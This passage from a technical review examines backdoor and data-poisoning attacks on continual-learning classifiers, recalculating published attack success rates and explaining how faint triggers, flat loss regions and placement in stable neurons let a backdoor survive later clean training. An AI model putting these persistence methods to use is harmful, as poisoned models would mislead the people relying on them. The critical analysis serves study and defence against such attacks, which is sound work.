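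Training on a later task with clean digits barely changes the weights attached to the border pixels. Those pixels are black again, so their values are zero and the gradients of their weights are zero too. Adam can still move a weight a little after its gradient vanishes, because it averages over recent steps. A proof in *The staircase property* (2021), a theoretical work on deep learning, also uses the fact that the loss gives a weight no gradient if the unit feeding it always outputs zero. The training procedure in that proof then sets such weights to zero. EWC has no comparable step, but adding ordinary weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would gradually weaken the frame's effect.

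This differs from the explanation that Umer and colleagues gave in 2020. They argued that EWC is vulnerable because an algorithm that preserves what the model has learned will also preserve misinformation. According to the derivation, EWC gives the frame's weights little protection even after the poisoned task. The border pixels are then 0.03 in 1% of the images, so their average square is 0.000009. A pixel near the centre with a value of 0.8 in half the images has an average square of 0.32, about 36,000 times as much (calculated, with equal δ). The frame's weights would survive because later images do not use them, and they would survive equally well under plain training with no protection. EWC does contribute the clean accuracy on the target task, and without that accuracy the trigger would have nothing to override.

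Preservation also cannot explain an attack on the last task, because there is no later training that could erase the backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024) later examined how well backdoors survive further training.

Two experiments would separate the explanations. One is to plant the frame in a model trained without EWC. The other is to freeze the weights from the border pixels during the poisoned task, which should greatly weaken the attack if the derivation is right.

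### How far the border argument reaches

The border of MNIST is not perfectly black. *The Backpropagation Algorithm Implemented on Spiking Neuromorphic Hardware* (2021) treated the outer four pixels on each side as empty space and cropped the images to 20 by 20 pixels. The frame is five pixels wide, so 384 of its 460 pixels lie in that margin and the other 76 can overlap the digit. An occasional stroke may appear even in the margin. A pixel with a value of 0.5 in one image out of a thousand would give its weights some importance, though only about 1/1,300 as much as the central pixel did in the last example.

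Rotation brings more strokes into the border. The corner of a 20-by-20 square and the edge of the full image are both about 14 pixels from the square's centre, so a stroke in that corner could reach the edge after a 45-degree turn (calculated). The first task uses upright digits and gives the border weights little importance, but the later rotated tasks may give them somewhat more.

Permuted MNIST provides a rough check. Its first task has ordinary digits with a black border. Each later task scatters the pixels, so parts of the digits land in the corners. The weights for the corner pixels become important, and clean images keep changing them. A trigger in the corner should therefore work less well than on split MNIST, where the corner stays black throughout. The 2020 results with the visible square fit this prediction. Umer and colleagues poisoned only the last task and put the square on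 half of the first task's test images. Accuracy fell by 21 percentage points on split MNIST and by less than 7 on permuted MNIST. But the two benchmarks also differ in the number of classes and in the choice of false labels, and either difference could account for the gap.

The argument depends on black pixels being exactly zero. Van de Ven and Tolias fed the split MNIST images to the network without preprocessing, so black pixels were zero in their experiments. Many developers subtract the mean brightness and divide by the standard deviation, which turns black into about −0.42 on MNIST. The border weights then have nonzero gradients and can gain importance. Generated images may also have borders that aren't exactly black, in which case replay could change the border weights where clean MNIST digits would not.

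The backdoor can weaken even if the first layer stays stable, because the frame's signal must also pass through a second hidden layer and the output layer to reach the false label, and later tasks change both. EWC slows those changes but does not prevent them. A first-layer unit that responds to the frame could therefore keep its border weights and still lose its influence on the score for 0.

The derivation fails at the first step on SVHN and CIFAR-10 because photographs have content up to the edge, so old tasks use the weights there and new images keep changing them. Networks for photographs are also usually convolutional. Their first layer adds up small patches rather than the whole image, so the many faint changes can combine only in later layers. Umer and Polikar still planted false memories on both collections, against generative replay. The attack therefore doesn't require an unused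 black border, though one may make it easier on MNIST.

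## What did the experiments find, and what do the numbers mean?

The three papers share one basic experiment. A model learns five tasks in order, the first is always the target, and the attacker poisons one or more later tasks at a rate of 1%. After the fifth task, the researchers put the trigger on test images from the first task but not on those from the other four. If the attack works, accuracy falls on the first task and stays about the same on the rest.

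The papers mostly report accuracy, but an attacker cares more about the attack success rate, which readers can often estimate from the published figures. By that measure, the 2020 attack through a single task was much weaker on permuted MNIST than its description suggests. The later attacks on MNIST were about as strong as claimed, and the results on house numbers are hard to interpret.

### 2020: a visible square against EWC

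Umer and colleagues attacked EWC in the task-incremental setting, using a grey nine-pixel square as the trigger. A "sustained" attack poisoned tasks 2 to 5, a "short-term" attack poisoned tasks 4 and 5, and an "acute" attack poisoned only task 5. On permuted MNIST, where each task has 60,000 training images, these attacks need about 2,400, 1,200 and 600 poisoned samples (calculated). On split MNIST, where tasks are smaller, the acute attack needs only about 120.

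The false label on permuted MNIST was always 0. On split MNIST it was the first digit of the current pair, so the attacker labelled marked 3s as 2s in the second task and marked 9s as 8s in the fifth.

The table shows the poisoned models' percentage accuracy on the first task when different shares of that task's test images carry the trigger. Without poisoning, accuracy was 97.79% on permuted MNIST and 98.11% on split MNIST. The last column is a calculation, explained below.

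| Benchmark and poisoned tasks | No triggers | 10% triggered | 25% triggered | 50% triggered | Accuracy lost on triggered images (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted, tasks 2–5 | 97.97 | 91.96 | 83.32 | 68.64 | 58.7 |
| Permuted, tasks 4–5 | 98.04 | 96.49 | 94.29 | 90.43 | 15.2 |
| Permuted, task 5 | 98.05 | 96.70 | 94.79 | 91.36 | 13.4 |
| Split, tasks 2–5 | 98.58 | 94.66 | 87.99 | 76.08 | 45.0 |
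| Split, tasks 4–5 | 98.25 | 94.52 | 87.85 | 75.98 | 44.5 |
| Split, task 5 | 96.36 | 92.81 | 86.38 | 75.13 | 42.5 |

Clean accuracy on the other four tasks hardly changed. The largest drop was on the fifth task of permuted MNIST, from 96.26% to 94.70% in the acute attack.

The figures in the middle columns mix clean and triggered images. If a share s of the test images carries the trigger, then

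accuracy = (1 − s) · accuracy on clean images + s · accuracy on triggered images

Dividing the fall in accuracy by s therefore gives the accuracy lost on only the triggered images. For the sustained attack on permuted MNIST, accuracy falls by 97.97 − 68.64 = 29.33 points at 50%, and 29.33 / 0.5 = 58.7. The 10% and 25% columns give similar values, 60.1 and 58.6. On split MNIST, those two columns give somewhat lower values than the 50% column, for example 39 and 42 compared with 45 for the sustained attack. But 10% of the first task's test images is only about 210 images, so chance may explain much of the difference.

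When the attacker poisons all four later tasks, the trigger causes the model to misclassify about 59% of triggered images on permuted MNIST. When the attacker poisons only the fifth task, the figure is about 13%, and the model still classifies 85% of triggered images correctly. These results do not support Umer and colleagues' claim that poisoning even a single task gives the attacker "complete control" of the model at test time.

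Poisoning a second task raised the loss by about 2 points, while poisoning two more raised it by another 43. The three schedules differ in the number of poisoned samples, the number of poisoned tasks and the timing, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Variety may have played a part, because each permuted task scatters the digits differently, and a model trained on the square alongside four different arrangements may be more likely to learn it as a separate signal. On split MNIST, however, the number of poisoned tasks made almost no difference.

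### Did the 2020 model give the attacker's label?

A loss of accuracy shows that the trigger causes errors, but a false memory also requires the model to give the false label. The 2020 results on split MNIST don't show whether it did.

In task-incremental learning, the model is told that an image comes from the first task and chooses only between 0 and 1. It therefore cannot give a triggered image any of the false labels planted in the later tasks (2, 4, 6 and 8), although Umer and colleagues expected it to. If all tasks share one output for "first digit of the pair", training the model to link the trigger to 2, 4, 6 or 8 also links it to 0. If each task has its own outputs, which is common in this setting, nothing in the poisoned data links the trigger to 0 rather than 1.

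The class counts add to the doubt. According to *Image classification using local tensor singular value decompositions* (2017), the MNIST test set has 980 zeros and 1,135 ones, so 53.7% of the first task's test images are 1s. The accuracy on triggered images comes to 53.6%, 53.7% and 53.9% for the three schedules (calculated from the 50% column). If Umer and colleagues put the trigger on a random half of the test images, two quite different models would give these figures:

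- One labels roughly 80% of the triggered 1s as 0 and leaves the triggered 0s alone, which is close to what the attacker wanted.
- The other labels every triggered image as 1, the opposite of what the attacker wanted.

The second fits all three schedules to within 0.3 points, though that may be a coincidence. A count of the labels the model gave to triggered images would settle the matter, but the paper doesn't report one.

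The paper also omits whether the triggered images included 0s. This matters less on permuted MNIST, because only 9.8% of the test images are 0s. If the triggered images were a random sample and the triggered 0s were still classified correctly, excluding the 0s raises the share of images that fail because of the trigger from 59% to about 65% for the sustained attack, and from 13% to about 15% for the acute one (calculated).

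### Why the single-task attack looks strongest on split MNIST

When half of the test images carried the trigger, accuracy on split MNIST was lowest after the acute attack, at 75.13%, compared with 76.08% after the sustained one. This surprised Umer and colleagues, because the acute attack poisons a quarter as many tasks. They considered the difference meaningful, not due to chance. They attributed it to the sustained attack linking the trigger to four false labels, which weakens each link, while the acute attack links it to one.

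But the acute model was already less accurate on clean images, at 96.36% compared with 98.58%. Half of the test images in this comparison are clean, so this difference alone lowers the acute model's overall accuracy by 1.1 points, more than the whole gap of 0.95 (calculated). The two models score almost the same on the triggered half. The acute attack lowers accuracy on triggered images slightly less, by 42.5 points compared with 45.0, so it is not the stronger attack.

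The lower clean accuracy might be a side effect of the attack or due to chance. The 2020 paper gives one figure for each experiment and no measure of how much the results vary between runs.

### 2021: a faint frame against five methods

In 2021 Umer and Polikar replaced the square with the nearly invisible frame. They poisoned tasks 2 to 5, attacked five methods and ran each attack ten times. They also made the test harsher and easier to interpret by putting the trigger on every test image of the first task except those of class 0. They left those out because their correct label is already the false label.

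The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The columns for the other tasks are averages over tasks 2 to 5, calculated from the published figures.

| Benchmark and setting | Method | First task, no attack | First task, attack | Other tasks, no attack | Other tasks, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated, domain-incremental | EWC | 88.2 | 9.7 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| | Online EWC | 87.1 | 9.7 | 95.2 | 95.2 |
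| | SI | 88.3 | 11.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| | DGR | 95.5 | 11.6 | 97.3 | 97.3 |
| | DGR with distillation | 96.8 | 10.5 | 98.1 | 98.2 |
| Split, domain-incremental | DGR | 96.1 | 44.9 | 95.2 | 95.7 |
| | DGR with distillation | 98.6 | 45.4 | 97.2 | 97.3 |
| Rotated, class-incremental | DGR | 72.9 | 8.9 | 90.2 | 89.7 |
| | DGR with distillation | 80.2 | 8.8 | 94.5 | 94.2 |
| Split, class-incremental | DGR | 84.1 | 42.0 | 92.0 | 90.9 |
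| | DGR with distillation | 95.0 | 43.0 | 92.6 | 92.2 |

The averages for the other tasks fall by at most 1.1 points, but individual tasks vary more. Under DGR, the third task dropped from 87.3% to 84.1% on class-incremental rotated MNIST and rose from 89.0% to 91.6% on domain-incremental split MNIST. Poisoning is unlikely to have improved the model, so differences of this size may reflect variation between runs. Umer and Polikar report the spread of results only for models under attack, which makes a firmer judgement hard.

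### What 10% and 45% mean

All the attacks in this table come close to complete success, although some leave accuracy near 10% and others near 45%. The difference comes from the share of clean class-0 images in the test. Let p be the share of the first task's test images that truly belong to class 0, a₀ the model's accuracy on them, and S the attack success rate. Then

accuracy under attack = p · a₀ + (1 − p) · (1 − S)

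The first term counts the clean class-0 images that the model classifies correctly, and the second counts the triggered images that it still classifies correctly.

With two classes the formula is exact, because a triggered image that does not get the false label must get the correct one. With ten classes it is exact only if every error goes to the false label. If the model labels a triggered 7 as a 3, the formula overestimates S, because accuracy falls even though the attack failed to produce a 0. Umer and Polikar state that the triggered images did go to class 0, but they report only accuracy in their tables.

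On rotated MNIST, 980 of the 10,000 test images are 0s, so p = 0.098. A completely successful attack on a model that recognises 98% of clean 0s leaves an accuracy of

0.098 × 0.98 + 0.902 × 0 = 9.6%

This is close to the 9.7% measured for EWC. Synaptic intelligence ended at 11.1%. If that model recognised every clean 0, it still classified about 1.5% of triggered images correctly, so the attack success rate was at most about 98.5% (calculated).

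On split MNIST, the first task contains only 0s and 1s, and p = 980 / 2,115 = 0.463. The same assumptions give 0.463 × 0.98 = 45.4%, which exactly matches the figure for DGR with distillation. The attack therefore works as well here as on rotated MNIST. Accuracy falls by 53 points instead of 86 because nearly half of the test images never carry the trigger.

The attacked model gets about 960 of the 980 clean 0s right and almost none of the 1,135 triggered 1s (calculated with the assumptions above). A model guessing at random between two classes would score about 50% overall, but it would get about half of each class right, and the attack success rate would be only 50%. In 2022 Umer and Polikar described a similar result of 45% as "essentially random guess", which makes the attack sound less precise than it was.

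The class-incremental results are a little lower because the models make more ordinary mistakes on clean 0s. If the attack always succeeded, DGR's 42.0% on split MNIST implies that it recognised about 91% of the clean 0s (calculated). In 2021, Umer and Polikar gave the same explanation and attributed these mistakes to causes unrelated to the attack.

In the class-incremental rotated MNIST experiment, each of the five tasks adds ten new classes, so the final model has 50 possible labels and random guessing would score 2%. The 2022 paper instead compares an accuracy of 8% with "random chance for a 10 class problem". The 8% comes from clean 0s that the model still classifies correctly.

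### 2022: one poisoned task

In the 2022 experiments, Umer and Polikar put poisoned samples only in the fifth task. They regarded this as the hardest case for the attacker, because the model has already learned everything else by then. They again averaged ten runs for each attack, and they added the SVHN and CIFAR-10 datasets.

The next table has the same layout as the previous one. The published figures are rounded to whole percentages, so small differences between the averages mean little.

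| Benchmark and setting | Method | First task, no attack | First task, attack | Other tasks, no attack | Other tasks, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST, domain-incremental | EWC | 88 | 10 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| | Online EWC | 87 | 11 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| | SI | 88 | 14 | 94.0 | 93.8 |
| | DGR | 95 | 11 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| | DGR with distillation | 97 | 11 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Split MNIST, domain-incremental | DGR | 96 | 46 | 95.0 | 95.5 |
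| | DGR with distillation | 98 | 45 | 97.3 | 97.5 |
| Split SVHN, domain-incremental | DGR | 63 | 14 | 80.0 | 77.3 |
| | DGR with distillation | 55 | 15 | 83.3 | 82.5 |
| Split CIFAR-10, domain-incremental | DGR | 81 | 40 | 74.3 | 73.3 |
| | DGR with distillation | 80 | 34 | 69.5 | 70.8 |
| Rotated MNIST, class-incremental | DGR | 73 | 8 | 90.0 | 89.8 |
| | DGR with distillation | 80 | 10 | 94.5 | 95.0 |
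| Split MNIST, class-incremental | DGR | 84 | 43 | 91.8 | 91.0 |
| | DGR with distillation | 95 | 44 | 92.8 | 92.8 |

On MNIST, poisoning one task worked almost as well as poisoning four. For EWC on rotated MNIST, accuracy on the first task fell from 88% to 10%, while rounded accuracy on each of the other four tasks did not change. Synaptic intelligence did slightly better than when the attacker poisoned four tasks. Its accuracy was 14%, which means it still classified about 5% of triggered images correctly, compared with about 1.5% with four poisoned tasks (both percentages are calculated, assuming that it recognised every clean 0).

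Almost all the MNIST figures without an attack match the 2021 figures after rounding. Umer and Polikar probably reused the same baseline, so they may have rerun only the experiments with the attack.

It is tempting to conclude that a faint frame works better than a visible square. With only the last task poisoned, the square turned about 13% of triggered images on permuted MNIST from right to wrong, while the frame caused nearly all of them to fail on rotated MNIST. But the two experiments differ in much more than the trigger:

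- The frame covers 460 pixels and the square covers nine.
- Rotated digits resemble each other across tasks far more than permuted ones do.
- The 2020 models knew which task each image came from, while the later ones did not. If the 2020 models had separate outputs for each task, no poisoned sample ever trained the outputs that they used for the first task.

An experiment with both triggers on the same benchmark would show how much each difference contributes.

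The results against EWC, online EWC and SI are the better evidence that a trigger transfers from one task to another, because in those experiments it works on upright digits that never contained it during training. Against generative replay, the attacker added the trigger to images from the target task itself. Those results show that replaying clean images does not block the backdoor, but they do not show that a trigger learned on 8s and 9s would work on 1s.

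### How much does the trigger do on photographs?

For SVHN and CIFAR-10, Umer and Polikar reported the attack success rate directly. On SVHN, it was 98% for DGR and 100% for DGR with distillation. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 99% and 100%. The attacks needed few images. *Graph-Based Continual Learning* (2020) describes the usual split of both datasets into five tasks of two consecutive classes, with 14,650 training images per task for SVHN and 10,000 for CIFAR-10. If Umer and Polikar used the same split, 1% of a task's training images is about 150 house numbers for SVHN or 100 photographs for CIFAR-10 (calculated).

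The attack success rate counts every triggered class-1 image that the model labels 0. The model would have labeled some of these 0 even without the trigger, so the rate overstates the trigger's effect. The overstatement is negligible on split MNIST, where clean accuracy is above 95%, but it could be large on SVHN, where accuracy on the first task was only 63% and 55% before any attack.

It is possible to estimate from the published figures. Let a₁ be the accuracy on class-1 images without the trigger. Then

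accuracy without attack = p · a₀ + (1 − p) · a₁

Subtracting the formula for accuracy under attack removes a₀, and rearranging gives

a₁ = (fall in accuracy) / (1 − p) + (1 − S)

This assumes that poisoning does not change how the model treats clean images from the first task, which the 2022 paper did not measure.

SVHN has far more 1s than 0s. *Learning Consistent Deep Generative Models from Sparse Data via Prediction Constraints* (2020) lists 7% of its 26,032 test images as 0s and 20% as 1s. If the first task is 0 against 1, p = 0.07 / 0.27 = 0.26. For DGR, accuracy fell by 49 points, so

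a₁ = 0.49 / 0.74 + 0.02 = 0.68

The model would therefore have labelled about 32% of the clean 1s as 0 without any trigger. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, according to *Group Distributionally Robust Dataset Distillation with Risk Minimization* (2024), so p is 0.5 for this dataset. The table gives the results for both datasets.

| | Class-1 images labelled 0 without a trigger (estimate) | With a trigger (reported) | Difference |
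|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, DGR | 32% | 98% | 66 points |
| SVHN, DGR with distillation | 46% | 100% | 54 points |
| CIFAR-10, DGR | 17% | 99% | 82 points |
| CIFAR-10, DGR with distillation | 8% | 100% | 92 points |

On SVHN, the model already mislabelled between a third and a half of the class-1 images as the attacker wanted. Rounding in the class shares and accuracies could shift these estimates by a few points. The measured success rates of 98% and 100% are correct, but they overstate the trigger's own effect.

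They also depend on which digits formed the first task. The original SVHN files label the digit 0 as 10, and a standard loading program (DagsHub hosts a copy) changes that label to 0. If Umer and Polikar had kept the original labels, the first task would probably have been 1 against 2. The share p would then be 0.20 / 0.36 = 0.56, and DGR's accuracy on clean images of the second digit would have to be about 112%, which is impossible, so 0 against 1 is the more likely pairing.

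A more serious problem with the SVHN experiment is that both models had mostly forgotten the first task, or had never learned it well, before the attacker did anything. Calculated from the same figures, the share of clean 0s recognised was only 48% for DGR and 58% with distillation. Averaged over the two digits, accuracy was 58% and 56% respectively, barely above the 50% expected from random guessing. A program that labelled every image 1 would have scored 74% on this task, well above either model.

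A false memory by definition overrides something the model had learned correctly, and on SVHN the model had little correct knowledge left to override. The experiment shows that the frame can steer a weak model towards a chosen label, which is still a security problem, but it adds little evidence that an attacker can displace old knowledge.

The CIFAR-10 results are the strongest evidence that the attack isn't limited to handwritten digits. The first task (airplanes against cars, if the classes are in their usual order) has the same number of images in each class, so accuracies of 81% and 80% are well above chance. Adding the trigger made the model mislabel most of the cars it would otherwise have recognised.

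### What the experiments did not vary

All three papers poisoned 1% of a task's data. The 2022 paper tested only that rate, although its abstract says the attack works with "as few as just 1%", which sounds like a minimum found by trying several. Ten poisoned photographs might have been enough on CIFAR-10, or the attack might have failed at fifty. The minimum matters to a developer who checks a sample of the incoming data, because rarer poison is harder to find.

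The experiments did not vary the strength of the trigger either. In 2020, Umer and colleagues left the amount of poison and the shape and intensity of the trigger for future work. The later papers introduced a new trigger but tested it at only one strength on each kind of image. Without results at several strengths, we can't tell how close the faint frame is to the faintest trigger the model can learn.

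The results may depend on Umer and Polikar's choice of the first task as the target and class 0 as the false label, which they describe as "without any loss of generality". Under EWC on rotated MNIST, the model had its lowest accuracy on the first task, at 88% compared with 96% or 97% on the others. The attack might be less effective on a task that the model had retained better. Class 0 may also be an easier or harder false label than another digit, since models confuse some digits more readily than others.

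The 2020 model was small, and the later papers do not describe the networks trained on the photographs. The images measured at most 32 by 32 pixels, and the finished models chose among at most 50 classes. The 2021 paper suggests that an attacker could make an autonomous vehicle mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, but the experiments added the trigger directly to the pixel values. On a road, a change of 0.03 would have to survive a camera, changing light and image compression to have that effect, and Umer and Polikar did not test whether it would.

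The figures in the tables above come from a single laboratory, and no other group appears to have published a replication. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* cites the 2020 and 2021 papers and studies backdoors in the same kind of model, but it tests a related attack rather than repeating the original experiments.

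## Does the false memory survive training on later clean tasks?

The experiments on rotated MNIST showed that poison in a later task can affect images of an earlier one. However, the original experiments, by Umer and colleagues and by Umer and Polikar, could not show whether the effect outlasts later clean tasks. The last task always contained poisoned samples, so each test took place straight after the model had trained on the trigger.

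The 2020 paper nevertheless states that the model "will not forget this misinformation over time". The claim matters because an attacker may get only one chance to contribute data, months before using the trigger, and the model will probably train on a good deal of clean data in between.

Later research suggests the claim is too strong. Ordinary backdoors tend to weaken as a model learns more tasks, but attackers who control part of the training can make them last. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that involved planting the faint frame in a middle task and tracking its effect through later clean tasks, so the evidence comes from related attacks.

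### Measuring persistence

A test of persistence needs the attack success rate after each task, not only at the end. Call it ASRᵢ after task i. If the attacker poisons task k, the fall since then is

backdoor forgetting after task i = ASRₖ − ASRᵢ

*BadGCL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition for attacks on the first task. Clean accuracy on the target task should be reported with both figures, because a model that has forgotten the task can give the false label by accident.

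The table follows two invented models through five tasks with two classes each. The attacker targets the first task and poisons only the second. All figures are percentages, except backdoor forgetting, which is in percentage points.

| After training on | Model A: attack success | Model A: backdoor forgetting | Model A: clean accuracy, task 1 | Model B: attack success | Model B: backdoor forgetting | Model B: clean accuracy, task 1 |
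|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 (clean) | – | – | 98 | – | – | 98 |
| Task 2 (poisoned) | 96 | 0 | 97 | 96 | 0 | 97 |
| Task 3 (clean) | 82 | 14 | 96 | 80 | 16 | 84 |
| Task 4 (clean) | 64 | 32 | 96 | 65 | 31 | 67 |
| Task 5 (clean) | 50 | 46 | 95 | 50 | 46 | 50 |

Both models end with an attack success rate of 50%. Model A still classifies 95% of clean images correctly, so without the trigger it would give the false label to only about 5% of them. The trigger therefore accounts for about 45 points, and roughly half of the backdoor's effect has survived. Model B performs at chance level, giving the false label to half of the images with or without the trigger, so it has lost both the backdoor and the task.

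The original experiments correspond to the row for task 2. Model A's success rate has fallen further than its 73% average from task 2 onwards shows.

### How ordinary backdoors fared on photographs

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, which Zhen Guo, Abhinav Kumar and Reza Tourani presented at USENIX Security 2025, tested this on images. In one comparison, they trained ResNet18, a common convolutional network, on the five tasks of split CIFAR-10 and planted each backdoor in the first task. One of the attacked models used Learning without Forgetting (LwF), a regularisation-based method that penalises the model when its outputs for old tasks drift from its earlier ones.

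The experiments compared two new attacks with three existing ones: BadNets, which uses a fixed pattern; the dynamic backdoor, whose pattern varies from image to image; and a clean-label attack, whose poisoned samples keep labels a human would accept. Under LwF, the average success rates across the five tasks were 92% and 90% for the new attacks, 75% for BadNets, 74% for the dynamic backdoor and 73% for the clean-label attack. Clean accuracy was similar for all five attacks, between 81% and 86%.

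Guo and colleagues report that the three older attacks became significantly less successful as the model learned new tasks, and conclude that existing backdoors are ineffective in continual learning. An average success rate of about 75% doesn't obviously support such a strong conclusion. If success fell in equal steps from 100% after the first task to 50% after the fifth, it would average 75%, and the backdoor might be useless by the end. But a fall from 80% to 70% would give the same average and leave the attacker with a working backdoor.

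Guo and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which makes heat maps of the image regions that contribute most to a label, on an example where the attacker wants the model to label a dog as a cat. The highlighted region moved from the trigger to the dog's face at task 2 for the clean-label attack, task 3 for BadNets and task 4 for the dynamic backdoor. The label then returned to "dog". With one of the new attacks, the highlighted region stayed on the trigger through all five tasks.

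This example is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from a model with generative replay (DGR) whose average accuracy on split CIFAR-10 was only 64% even without an attack, and guessing would give 50% because each task has two classes. The labels are also puzzling, because the paper elsewhere describes the first task as airplanes and cars, and in CIFAR-10's usual order cats and dogs belong to the second and third tasks. A success rate for each task would be more informative than the sequence of labels for a single image.

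### Why clean training can erase a backdoor

Clean data contain nothing that contradicts the trigger, so it may seem odd that training on them removes a backdoor. Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024), in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, looked at how this happens during fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model, usually on a small dataset. They planted a BadNets backdoor in a network and fine-tuned it on clean images. They then examined the models lying on a straight line between the two sets of parameters:

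θ(α) = (1 − α) · θ_B + α · θ_F

Here θ_B and θ_F are the parameters of the backdoored and fine-tuned models, and α runs from 0 to 1. Clean accuracy hardly changed along the line, but the attack success rate fell almost to zero. The same happened on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs.

Many parameter settings fit the clean images about equally well, and only some of them contain the backdoor. Clean training can remove the backdoor because losing it does not raise the training loss. Catastrophic forgetting of old tasks happens for the same reason.

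How quickly the backdoor disappears depends partly on the shape of the loss around it. At a minimum, moving the parameters a distance d raises the loss by approximately

rise in loss ≈ ½ · c · d²

where c is the curvature in the direction of the move. Take a backdoored model that gives a triggered image the false label with a probability of 99%, and let d be 0.1 (all figures invented). In a sharp region with c = 200, the loss on that image rises by 1, and the probability drops to about 36%. In a flat region with c = 2, the loss rises by 0.01 and the probability stays at 98%.

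Pham and colleagues used this to build a more durable backdoor through what they call sequential backdoor learning. The attacker first trains on clean and poisoned data with an optimiser that favours flat regions, then continues on clean data while a continual learning technique such as EWC keeps the model close to its backdoored state. When Pham and colleagues fine-tuned the resulting model, the attack success rate remained high along the line between its weights before and after fine-tuning.

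This attacker trains the whole model before handing it over, which the attacker in the false-memory papers cannot do. The later training is also milder than in continual learning, because fine-tuning uses clean images of the same classes, whereas a new task may bring very different classes. But flatness can arise without an attacker. Pham and colleagues note that some continual-learning methods seek flat regions because they reduce catastrophic forgetting. A developer using such a method might therefore preserve a backdoor by accident, though they did not test this.

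### Backdoors in parameters that move little

Guo and colleagues made their own backdoors last by choosing where in the network to put them. They had observed that later training changes some parameters more than others.

To measure this, they trained ResNet18 on split CIFAR-10 with A-GEM, a replay method that stores some old examples and restricts updates that would harm performance on them. After the first task, they picked 200 neurons important for it, using the same kind of score as EWC, and another 200 at random. They then trained on the other four tasks. The important neurons' weights changed by 0.05 on average and the random neurons' by 0.36. An appendix gives averages of 0.30 and 0.90 for what seems to be the same setup. The random neurons' weights changed about seven times as much as the important neurons' in the first set of figures, but three times as much in the appendix (calculated).

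The proposed explanation is that different tasks rely on mostly different neurons. For any pair of tasks, the number of neurons that both used was at most 6.4% of the number that at least one used. Training on later tasks should therefore do little to change the neurons that the first task depends on, and methods against forgetting protect those neurons further.

A comparison of two placements supports this account. When Guo and colleagues put the backdoor in the stable neurons, the loss on triggered images stayed low through all five tasks. When they put it in random neurons, the loss rose sharply from the second task onwards. They repeated the experiment with twenty random seeds, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

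In ordinary data poisoning, training determines which weights carry the backdoor. Some of these weights may also be important for the clean task, and others may not. If later training changes only some of them, the backdoor could weaken gradually, which would fit the declines under LwF.

### What the persistent attackers control

The attack that uses stable neurons is called the latent task backdoor. The attacker controls the training of one task, including how the loss is calculated, and the model then learns all later tasks from clean data with unaltered code. Guo and colleagues tested the attack on six continual-learning methods, two networks and three image datasets. The average success rate was about 90% for both regularisation-based and replay methods, and the lowest was 82%.

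They also started the attack at different points in the sequence. With EWC on the ten tasks of permuted MNIST, success ranged from 81% to 97% and fell by less than 1.4 points per task on average. Over nine further tasks, the drop would total at most about 13 points (calculated). On split CIFAR-10, the type of trigger made a modest difference. A small square with random colours and positions reduced success by 5 points under LwF and 2 under DGR, and an orange ball photographed in real scenes still worked in 86% and 82% of cases. None of these triggers was a faint frame.

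Some of the high attack success rates mean little because the model had hardly learned the tasks. On permuted MNIST with DGR, the attack on ResNet18 succeeded 91% of the time, but the model's clean accuracy was 35%, compared with only 37% without an attack.

Their other attack, the blind task backdoor, scored slightly higher in the comparison under LwF, at 92%. The attacker hides a change in the code that computes the loss, and the developer unknowingly runs it. The altered loss applies to every task, so the later tasks are not clean. The 92% therefore shows that the attacker can maintain a backdoor by continuing to interfere, but it doesn't measure whether the backdoor survives after the interference stops. Li and colleagues left this attack out of their own comparison because they allowed the attacker to intervene only in the first task.

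Both attackers have more power than Umer and his co-authors assumed. One publishes a trained model for others to develop further, and the other trains one stage for a client, so both can choose which neurons will hold the backdoor. A person who only contributes a few mislabelled images to a dataset doesn't have that control. Of the five attacks, BadNets is the closest to the one in the founding papers, since it uses a fixed pattern and wrong labels, and it was among those that faded.

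Guo and colleagues usually poisoned the first task and then checked whether the attack still worked as the model learned later ones. A false memory, however, has to work on images from a task that came before the poisoned one. They do not separately report success on such images, so their results are evidence only about persistence.

### A black patch in a black corner

Guo and colleagues describe the trigger in their MNIST experiments as a patch of 4 by 4 pixels with the value 0 in the bottom right corner. That corner is already black in nearly every MNIST image, and black is usually stored as 0, so the patch would seem to change nothing in those images.

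It would have an effect if the program normalised the images first, because 0 would then stand for the mean brightness, a dark grey at about level 33 of 255 (calculated), instead of black. The paper does not mention normalisation.

The results show that the patch must have changed the images. With LwF and ResNet18 on split MNIST, the attack success rate was 91% and average clean accuracy was 98%. If the triggered images had been identical to the clean ones, the model would have misclassified 91% of one of the two digits in the first task without any trigger, limiting its accuracy on that task to at most 58%. Even with perfect scores on the other four tasks, its average accuracy could not have exceeded about 92% (calculated, assuming that the success rate refers to the first task).

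Normalisation is the simplest explanation. If it is correct, these experiments do not test the earlier argument about border pixels, because that argument requires the border to be exactly 0.

### Sequences of 20 to 35 tasks

Five tasks are few for a system meant to keep learning. *BadGCL* covers much longer sequences, although its data are graphs instead of images. A graph consists of nodes joined by links, such as research papers joined by citations. The model sorts the nodes into classes by repeatedly combining information about each node with information about its neighbours. The trigger is a small group of extra nodes that the attacker attaches to the node they want misclassified.

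Li and colleagues used four datasets, divided into 20, 20, 23 and 35 tasks of two classes each. The attacker knows the details of the model, controls its training during the first task and can poison a small share of that task's data. All later tasks are clean. The researchers tested their own attack, eight existing attacks on graphs, an adapted latent task backdoor, and P-Trojan, an attack designed for language models.

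The table gives the range of attack success rates after the last task. It covers three continual-learning methods on all four collections in the task-incremental setting, and two in the class-incremental setting.

| Attack | Task-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|
| Eight existing graph attacks | 46–69% | 3–7% |
| Latent task backdoor, adapted | 77–85% | 3–6% |
| P-Trojan, adapted | 84–91% | 58–69% |
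| BadGCL | 95–99.9% | 94–99.9% |

Guessing would give a different success rate in each column. In the task-incremental setting, the model chooses between two classes, so guessing would succeed about 50% of the time. The existing graph attacks ended near that level in many cases. In the class-incremental setting, the model chooses among 40 to 70 classes by the end, so guessing would succeed 1% to 3% of the time (calculated).

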